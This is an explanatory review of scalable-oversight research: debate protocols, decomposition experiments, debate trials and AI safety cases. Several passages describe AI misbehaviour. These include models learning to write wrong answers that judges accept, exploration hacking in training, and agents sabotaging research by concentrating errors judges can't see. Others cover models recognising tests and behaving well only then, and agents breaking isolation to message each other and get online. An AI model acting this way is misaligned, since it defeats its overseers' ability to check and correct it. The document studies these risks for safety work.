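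A judge with a consistent bias causes a different problem. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the same post, imagined people who rate any cheerfully worded claim as probable. Alice chooses the wording, so she could make their probabilities inconsistent. Bob would then lose whether he matched those probabilities or stayed consistent. Irving answered that debate is a quicker way to evaluate a large tree of human judgements, and that a biased judge can spoil the result even if someone evaluates the whole tree. He mentioned that people like to believe new safety schemes will work, which matters if AI systems propose such schemes and people judge them.

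Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. As the LessWrong user gustaf records in *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, using the height of his hand to show its degree, as the two had agreed.

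In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky gave one of his reasons for doubting schemes like debate. He argued that once AI systems can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, they could act as a single agent, so people can't keep playing them against each other. Irving argues that the rules of debate can make honesty the winning strategy, so that training pushes the debaters, Alice and Bob, towards it, provided that Bob knows what Alice knows.

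Two copies of the same model are the most evenly matched opponents, but they would probably also find it easiest to coordinate. Rewarding each debater only for beating the other gives them a reason not to coordinate, as long as they care about the reward. The theorems assume that at least one debater follows the honest strategy, but they can't guarantee that training will produce such a debater.

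## Experiments with decomposition

The theorems about debate assume that someone can split a claim into suitable parts and that a judge gets each part right. Experiments with AI models and people test how well these assumptions hold. The tasks range from a disk puzzle, where each step has one right answer, to claims about COVID-19, where the last check depends on someone's interpretation of the evidence.

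### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading AI models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved it with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

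The solution is right only if every move is right, so the aggregation rule is AND. By the union bound, guaranteeing a 95% chance of success takes an error rate of about one in 21 million per move. The language model behind the system, GPT-4.1 mini, made roughly one error in 1,000. The system closed the gap by voting on every move:

1. A fresh copy of the model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and nothing else.
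2. It replies with the next move and the resulting position.
3. The system throws away replies that are too long or badly formatted, and collects more until one reply is ahead of every other by k votes.
4. The winning position goes to the next copy.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with each other. The right reply then wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With one error in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, which is what Meyerson and colleagues used, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. Their formula gives these leads for a 95% chance of finishing without an error:

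| Chance that one reply is wrong | Lead needed for a million moves | Lead needed for a billion moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 11 |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the model's errors nearly were. When it went through the same 10,000 moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. But a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies helped most with these hard moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong around 10% of the time. When the system kept such replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than we would expect if errors were independent.

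Voting was possible because the steps were short and exact. For voting to work, the right answer must come up more often than any wrong one, and there must be a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Under the given strategy, each position has exactly one correct next move, and a program can compare two moves character by character. If each copy had made 10,000 moves at a time, only about one reply in 22,000 would have been entirely correct, and collecting enough correct replies to win a vote would have cost far too much.

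Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt, so the experiment tests whether models can carry out a decomposition. They acknowledge that finding a strategy is a separate problem and that a short program could solve the puzzle. As with trials that share a faulty cuff, voting can't correct a mistake that most copies make, and the next copy would then start from the wrong position. *LEAD* (2026), which uses one-step-at-a-time prompting on Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, calls this kind of problem the "no-recovery bottleneck" in its title.

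### Grading proofs written in words

The steps of an ordinary mathematical proof vary a lot in size, and two correct proofs may share no lines, so comparing replies doesn't work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs instead. The grader lists the faults it finds and gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs by the same rules, and training rewarded the grader for coming close to their scores.

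Under that reward, a grader that gave a bad proof the right low score earned full marks even if the faults it listed didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether each fault in the grader's reports was real and whether the faults justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the result. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. The figure of 0.96 deserves some caution, because it comes from the second model, whose checks the grader was trained to pass.

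As in debate, confirming a fault is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues could label new proofs with little human help. They graded each proof many times to look for faults, checked each reported fault several times, and decided by vote whether it was real. A proof got full marks if no reported fault was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

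For hard contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, graded each 64 times, and revised the best ones until one passed all 64 gradings or it had done 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are better evidence than the 0.96, but they cover only a few contests and don't show how much the second model contributed.

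Passing 64 gradings is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gradings may all miss the same kind of flaw. If each grading had an independent 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it in about one in 850 proofs that contained it. But if the model never recognises that kind of flaw, 64 gradings are no more likely to catch it than one. Translating the proof into Lean would remove this doubt.

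### Splitting a text into atomic claims

A biography or a news report has no formal version that could be checked instead. Fact-checking researchers commonly split such a text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and compare each claim with a source. These smallest checks are empirical, because a person or a program has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

Min and colleagues (2023) made the method popular with *FActScore*, which scores a generated biography by the share of its atomic claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. A year later Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, in which a language model checks each claim with Google searches. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, and the researchers found it right in 76 of 100 disagreements they examined.

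This kind of score is an average, so a single mistake in a text of 50 claims lowers it by only two percentage points. The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text. One true and one false statement score 50%, but if the true one is split into three true claims, the score becomes 75%. People and models sometimes split the same text differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) criticizes published methods because they usually don't fully specify the rules for splitting and checking.

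A checker usually combines its verdicts on the parts of a compound claim with AND, which is much stricter. *MiniCheck* (2024) accepted a claim only if a document supported all of its atomic facts, typically two to four. Compared with judging the claim whole, this did not improve GPT-4's results, helped some smaller checkers and hurt others, and took two to four times as much computation. This is probably partly because false rejections add up, as they did for the reviewer with 20 checks. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts will reject 14% of true claims with three parts.

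There are also good reasons to split claims. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), when the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, a model that judges the whole claim in one pass may give the contradiction too little weight. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a related fault in its own system, which sometimes failed to split a compound claim and accepted it on partial evidence.

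The benefit of splitting a claim seems to depend on whether each subclaim gets its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often a checker's positive verdicts are right with the share of real positives it finds. On PHEMEPlus, a collection of social-media rumours, splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 when every subclaim came with matching evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for each subclaim made almost no difference. On the MMM-Fact dataset, adding noisy subclaims without evidence lowered macro-F1, the average of F1 over the possible verdicts, by 0.0672.

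Splitting claims about numbers also gave a negative result. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting each claim into yes-or-no questions made a model's verdicts worse, mainly because some of the questions concerned side issues and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. Splitting added little because the model already covered the different aspects of a claim when it reasoned through it several times. Hu, Long and Wang describe the same trade-off between accuracy and the noise that splitting adds in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025).

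Splitting a claim can also remove context. For example, the invented sentence "The firm recalled the drug in March because two patients had died" splits into "the firm recalled the drug in March" and "two patients had died". Both could be true even if the firm recalled the drug over a misprinted label. The split omits the leaf for "because", which corresponds to the entry in a proof tree stating that the lemmas together imply the theorem.

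### Deleting claims until an error rate holds

Instead of giving a verdict on a whole answer, a program can delete its doubtful parts. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a way to do this with a stated error rate in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Suppose developers want at most 10% of a model's answers to contain anything false:

1. They collect 99 questions of the kind users will ask, let the model answer them, and split the answers into subclaims.
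2. People mark every subclaim true or false.
3. A scoring method gives every subclaim a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. For each answer, the developers write down the confidence of its highest-scoring false subclaim, or 0 if it has none. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only true subclaims.
5. They sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th from the bottom as the cut-off, say 0.82.
6. In every new answer, the program deletes all subclaims that score 0.82 or less and joins up the rest.

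With n marked answers and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the number at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 marked answers and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th number. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its answer's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off. In that case, the program has deleted every false subclaim.

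This argument holds even if errors within an answer are dependent. The union bound would split the 10% among the subclaims, leaving 0.5% for each of 20. The conformal method instead calibrates on whole answers, so it allows for false subclaims that come in clusters. The number of marked answers limits how low an error rate the method can guarantee. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 marked answers, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list, and the only safe course is to delete everything.

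The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the old ones, and it fails if users start asking about a subject on which the model is overconfident. It also holds only on average, so if one question in ten is about drug doses, the method could get every one of those wrong and still meet the guarantee. The human marks have to be right. If the program deletes everything in an answer, the answer counts as correct, although it is useless.

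Deleting claims causes more trouble in a chain of reasoning, where a remaining step may rely on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such chains, using a graph of which claims follow from which to keep the remaining argument coherent. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may not be available in practice. Somebody has to draw the graph for a scientific argument, whereas a formal proof already includes it.

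### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

In 2020 Ought, the group behind factored cognition, tested decomposition directly by having people judge arguments one step at a time instead of as a whole. Most later trials have tested debate, usually comparing it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In many designs, that answer is wrong half the time.

In early experiments, whether debate helped judges depended on who could see the evidence. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges and let human debaters quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful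 Answers*, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave model judges the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier gain therefore probably came from debaters passing on text that the judge couldn't see.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. They chose tasks whose answers could be checked exactly: 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

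| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | grids | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | grids | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though Qwen3.5-122B's gain fell by half, to 7.3 points, with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work.

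In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which the critic helped the judge. A program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have subtree sizes adding up to s, and it ruled out only values of s below n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge rederived this bound, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program it had previously accepted. In another case, the critic correctly said that a different program failed at n = 0, but the judge wrote down a special case for n = 0 that the code didn't contain and dismissed the objection.

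Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and when the judge treats an objection as something to verify. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did some checking of its own for 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy and 31% with a critic. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the study can't show which matters more. With five pairings, either could be a side effect of general ability.

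Better verdicts are useful for training only if the model being trained can't learn to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on contest-style maths problems. A weaker model judged whether each answer was right, and its verdict was the reward. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

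The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training went on. That is valuable when there are no true answers to show when to stop training. This result required limiting the critic to 150 words. In trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct final answers, which don't guarantee sound reasoning. Elasky and colleagues collected recent olympiad problems to rule out memorised solutions. They found that models still reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, so on such problems a critic can refute a step without refuting the answer.

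### People judging factual claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave 68 people claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim, with sources, in 448 debate sessions, and a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side in 448 consultancy sessions.

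| Judges | After debate | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 70.1% right | 60.0% right |
| Mainstream | 71.1% right | 55.9% right |
| Sceptical | 69.0% right | 64.3% right |

The difference for sceptical judges is not statistically significant. The sessions also provide less information than 896 separate people would, because each participant judged several claims.

Much of the overall difference comes from how badly consultants misled judges when they argued for the wrong answer. In the study, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If judges reacted the same way whatever the consultant's record, a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time would have done better than debate. Debate therefore looks most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the consultant, which is the situation scalable oversight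 has to deal with.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study on less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They recruited 507 people across five conditions, and each person judged a single case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

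The rise is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less certain. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the final nine-point difference has a margin of error of around 15 points. The debate group also started ten points lower, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean. When the researchers asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy was 58.4%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

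Combining several human judges' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more judges didn't help, which is to be expected if copies of a model make the same mistakes. In panels of seven copies that discussed each case, judges in a minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while judges in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. When the panel was made up of different models, judges in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

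Reviewing AI research is closer to what safety researchers want from these methods. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested how well model judges could tell sabotaged research projects from honest ones. Debate gave little or no benefit over a lone judge. Another decomposition used many agents in parallel, each investigating one narrow way the project might have been sabotaged. It scored about 0.09 higher on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged project looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. That difference is within noise, and the work is ongoing.

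### Do exact leaves make the difference?

The most striking success, a million moves without an error, came on the task with the most exact steps. Splitting ordinary factual claims changed F1 by between about +0.06 and −0.07. This is what the theory would lead one to expect, but the debate trials don't show such a clear order:

| Study | What the judge had to settle | Compared with | Difference made by debate |
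| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elasky and colleagues | whether a program or grid is right | consultancy | 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three pairings, about none in two |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | whether a maths answer is right | training without a critic | 2 points of peak accuracy |
| Rahman and colleagues | whether a COVID-19 claim is true | consultancy | 10 points of accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | which of two factual statements is true | consultancy | 9 points of final accuracy, within the margin of error |
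| Yudelson and colleagues | whether a research project is sabotaged | a lone judge | little or none |

The rows differ in their models, baselines and measures as well as in their leaves, so the table can't show how much exact leaves contribute. For example, a consultant who is wrong half the time is an easier baseline to beat than a judge who works alone. The people in the COVID-19 study also learned about sources they hadn't read, while the judges of programs could already see the whole program.

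The exactness of program outputs also helped the experimenters more than the judges. Elasky and colleagues could score every verdict because a program's output is either right or wrong, but their judges had to trace the code by reasoning, and one traced a line that wasn't in the code. A cleaner test would give the same judge the same debates twice, once with a way to run the critic's counterexample and once without, so that only the exactness of the last check changed.

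These trials also provide little evidence about deep trees. Splitting a text into atomic claims, or a puzzle into single moves, creates only one level. In the debates over programs and grids, judges did as well after the critic's first message as after the full exchange, so Elasky and colleagues measured no benefit from the repeated narrowing of the dispute that the theorems rely on. Only small trials have tested recursive splitting. In one, Meyerson and colleagues let agents repeatedly split long multiplications in two, voting on each split. They describe the results as promising but preliminary.

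## Safety cases that mix proof, measurement and judgement

A company that wants to deploy an AI system may have theorems about its training method, results from many tests, and the opinions of experts. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear engineers wrote safety cases long before AI developers did.

A safety case is a decomposition tree. In a common notation called "claims, arguments, evidence", the main claim splits into subclaims, and the leaves are pieces of evidence such as a proof, a test result or a survey of experts. If the subclaims don't logically imply the claim above them, a "side-claim" has to explain why they are enough. The side-claim corresponds to the entry in a proof tree stating that the lemmas together imply the theorem. The notation also has a symbol for defeaters, which are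 possible facts that would undermine part of the case.

Early sketches of AI safety cases argued that a model couldn't cause serious harm, or that its developer could contain it if it tried to cause such harm. An alignment safety case has to show that a model won't cause serious harm even though it could. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that work on AI safety cases has drifted from the engineering practice it borrows from. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to decide how to reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly written theirs to justify deployment after development ends.

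### A safety case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another copy, the agent, runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent sends back something like a research paper, and then staff reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

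The company trains the model through debate to be honest, which here means giving correct answers. The case for the agent has four main claims:

| Claim | Proof | Measurement | Judgement or assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Training has found nearly the best strategies for both debaters | Such strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power | More training brings little improvement | The model isn't avoiding better strategies on purpose |
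| 2. With those strategies, few answers are wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument | Trial debates compare judges' verdicts with known answers | Examining every argument would lead to the truth |
| 3. The error rate stays low in use | A limit on the harm done between rounds of retraining | Debates about the agent's actual work | Staff retrain the model often enough |
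| 4. That error rate is tolerable | Arithmetic on the number of bad actions | Outside checks that staff follow the procedure | Sabotage would take many bad actions |

The biggest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. Training then appears to have finished when it hasn't. One test would be to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score barely falls, it was probably not exploration hacking. But Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

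Nobody can check a superhuman model's answers directly, so the second claim instead compares debate with an imaginary process, called M, that would write out every argument and counterargument and put each branch to a judge. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M. That theorem is itself a leaf that can fail. The 2025 version for prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, was wrong and had to be corrected in July 2026.

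No theorem can show that M's answers are true, because M relies on judges. In training, the judge would be a model that imitates people, so the safety case has to limit two errors: the gap between people's judgements and the truth, and the gap between the model's judgements and people's. Researchers could check judges' answers against known ones in mathematics, but judges who do well there may do badly on questions without known answers. A debater might also change the meaning of a word between subclaims, as in the iceberg example. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

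Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes in their diagram blank. One is for evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, and the other is for evidence that small errors in the inputs to M wouldn't change its answers. They don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. The sketch is useful mainly as a list of research problems. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes how the UK AISI alignment team uses safety cases to divide up its work.

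### Low average error and rare disasters

Debate training can at best limit the share of wrong answers. Let ρ now stand for the most harm that one decision can do (not for sensitivity, as before), k for the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T for the total number of decisions and ε′ for the error rate after training. Buhl and colleagues give a limit on the total harm that grows in proportion to

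ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term comes from the delay before retraining corrects a new kind of mistake. Averaged over all decisions, it shrinks as T grows. The second term doesn't shrink, because the remaining errors keep happening at the same rate. With an error rate of 0.1%, a million decisions include 1,000 wrong ones. The company may accept that if the worst mistake wastes a day of computing, but it can't accept even one mistake that releases a dangerous system.

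The fourth claim therefore requires that no small number of bad actions can cause a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 50 bad actions. The agent then takes ten bad actions per run on average. If they occur independently, fewer than one run in 10^18 will have 50 or more.

An agent that wanted to sabotage research could instead concentrate its errors in a few runs. Making 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others also averages ten per run. Markov's inequality, given only that average, guarantees that at most 20% of runs contain 50 or more bad actions. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require an error rate of one in 200 million. In the sketch, debates examine every action and the model is retrained on the results, which makes it harder to concentrate errors this way,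 but a coordinated agent would choose errors that the judges can't see.

The argument also depends on each run being isolated from the others, and isolation has failed in practice. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. They were supposed to be cut off from each other and from the internet, but they used an internal service for software packages to leave each other messages and get online.

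If a few errors can cause a disaster, the third and fourth claims both fail, because retraining afterwards comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would help but wouldn't completely solve the problem.

### Three million trials without a failure

Developers could also try to bound the rate of disasters directly by testing. By the rule of three, they would need about three million independent, representative trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. If each trial took 12 hours and the trials ran one at a time in a single data centre, they would take about 4,100 years. If one trial failed, developers would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

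A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high for a system that people use many times a day. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure over the system's working life is at most 5%, developers need about 58 failure-free trials for every future use. Testing before release can't provide that many trials for a widely used system.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the three million trials take place in only 3,000 different test environments, and each environment either always triggers the failure or never does. The trials then provide only as much information as 3,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to one in 1,000.

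Tests reveal even less about a system that can recognise them. Suppose a model detects 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only 30,000 of the three million trials then show how it behaves in real use, so the bound on its failure rate there is one in 10,000. If it detects every test, the trials give no bound. Developers can't assume the 99% figure, since a model that hides its intentions may also hide that it has recognised a test.

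Changed conditions make test results unreliable even when a system has no such intentions. If 1% of real cases are of a kind absent from testing, and the system fails in 1% of those, its overall failure rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the tested limit of one in a million.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *automated alignment is harder than you think*, an engineer who works on verifying physical AI systems recommends measuring coverage, meaning how many of the relevant situations the tests include. People and AI systems can keep looking for types of situation the tests have missed. The commenter concedes that this search never ends and doesn't solve the problem of systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

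### Mistakes that judges share

Random mistakes by judges tend to average out over many debates, but shared mistakes don't. In the sketch, the company uses a research paper only if it survives all n debates. Suppose each debate misses a false paper 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, about one false paper in ten million survives ten debates. But if 10% of false papers contain a flaw that no judge recognises, at least 10% of false papers survive, however many debates the company holds. Training also rewards the model for exploiting shared mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind.

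Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial remedy in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It starts from the assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob gets an extra power with two rules:

- Bob chooses a set of questions and may rewrite the human answers to them however he likes.
- The set may contain at most a fraction ε of questions.

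Bob can therefore simulate any pattern of human error that the assumption allows, including the worst one for Alice. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive every such pattern. The set of questions Bob rejects is too large for him to write out, so the protocol queries a saved copy of him about each question, as in cross-examination. A judge can sample questions to check that the copy doesn't reject too many.

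The hard part is choosing which questions to measure ε over. Suppose people get at most one in 1,000 ordinary questions wrong. They could still be wrong about every question of some strange kind that makes up less than one in 1,000 of that set, and trained debaters may steer towards those questions. Irving points out that researchers can observe which questions the debaters reach. They could measure ε over those instead, but would then have to assume that people are usually right about strange questions too.

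A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides a partial check. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This finds roughly the most cautious setting at which the system is still useful, but that setting may be less cautious than developers need.

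The same commenter imagined a debate about whether one computer program halts. Bob could use his whole allowance to rewrite the answers about that program, since they are a tiny share of the answers about all programs. This seems a serious problem for safety cases, which are usually about one system. Preventing it would require ε to apply to questions about that system alone.

### Evidence produced by similar models

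AI systems may eventually produce most of the evidence in a safety case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model by mistake, even if none of those systems is trying to deceive them. The argument is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

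If people reward work that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people tend to miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that human researchers rarely make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Evidence can mislead even if each paper is correct within its own scope. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. With invented numbers, suppose scheming seemed 50% likely beforehand, and each paper was certain to be reassuring if the model weren't scheming but had a one in three chance of being reassuring if it were. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results lower the probability of scheming to about 0.0017%.

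Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on a wrong theory of how such models behave, and so would be reassuring even if the model were scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it there. The shared theory has the same effect as the shared blood-pressure cuff but is harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that comparing papers in pairs isn't enough, because groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do.

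In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't count on this, because a mistake might be discovered only after a company has deployed a dangerous model. They also think existing debate protocols don't combine correlated evidence well. One of their suggestions is to have an agent design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found, so that people have fewer results to check and combine.

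A LessWrong commenter replied that people will trust AI-generated research less. On this view, millions of AI papers might persuade readers only as much as thousands of human papers would, so the main harm would be lost productivity, not overconfidence. This is plausible, but readers have to discount the whole body of work and not just each paper. If each of 1,000 papers shifts the odds by 1% in the same direction, someone who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent ends up at about 21,000 to 1.

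Another commenter compared the problem to the models banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. Analysts had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so more data from the same period would not have revealed the danger.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives some evidence that AI systems can do useful safety research. It covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, which is the kind of work Bowkis and colleagues are worried about.

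### How to state confidence in a mixed tree

If experts are 90% sure of each of the four claims in the debate sketch, and their doubts are independent, there is a 66% chance that all four are true. Without assuming independence, the union bound guarantees at least 60%. These figures are close, so whether the claims are independent matters less here than whether the 90% figures are meaningful. Either figure is only a lower limit on the chance that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails.

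Multiplying the confidence in each claim shows that one weak claim limits the whole case. If experts are 99% sure that the judges don't share a serious bias, the case can't support more than 99% confidence, even if the theorems are certain and three million trials went well. But a number can also hide how little supports it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

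Another approach is to look for reasons why the case might be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A test in which the agent faked data would rebut the claim that it is honest, while evidence that the agent knew it was being tested would only undercut that claim.

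*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple way to report a search for defeaters, called a Baconian probability, though it isn't a probability in the usual sense. A case with 12 known defeaters, 10 of them resolved, scores 10|12. An analyst who finds and resolves only two defeaters scores 2|2, which looks better than 18|20 but may only mean that the analyst didn't search very hard.

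Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), makes the search for defeaters systematic. Its users build a positive argument, look for defeaters, and decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts. They may also attach probabilities to the positive argument but, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

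According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the framework treats a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top-level claim. In the debate sketch, nobody has ruled out exploration hacking, so under this rule the claim that the agent is safe is unsupported. Someone who multiplied probabilities instead could assign that step a probability of 50% and still produce a figure for the whole case.

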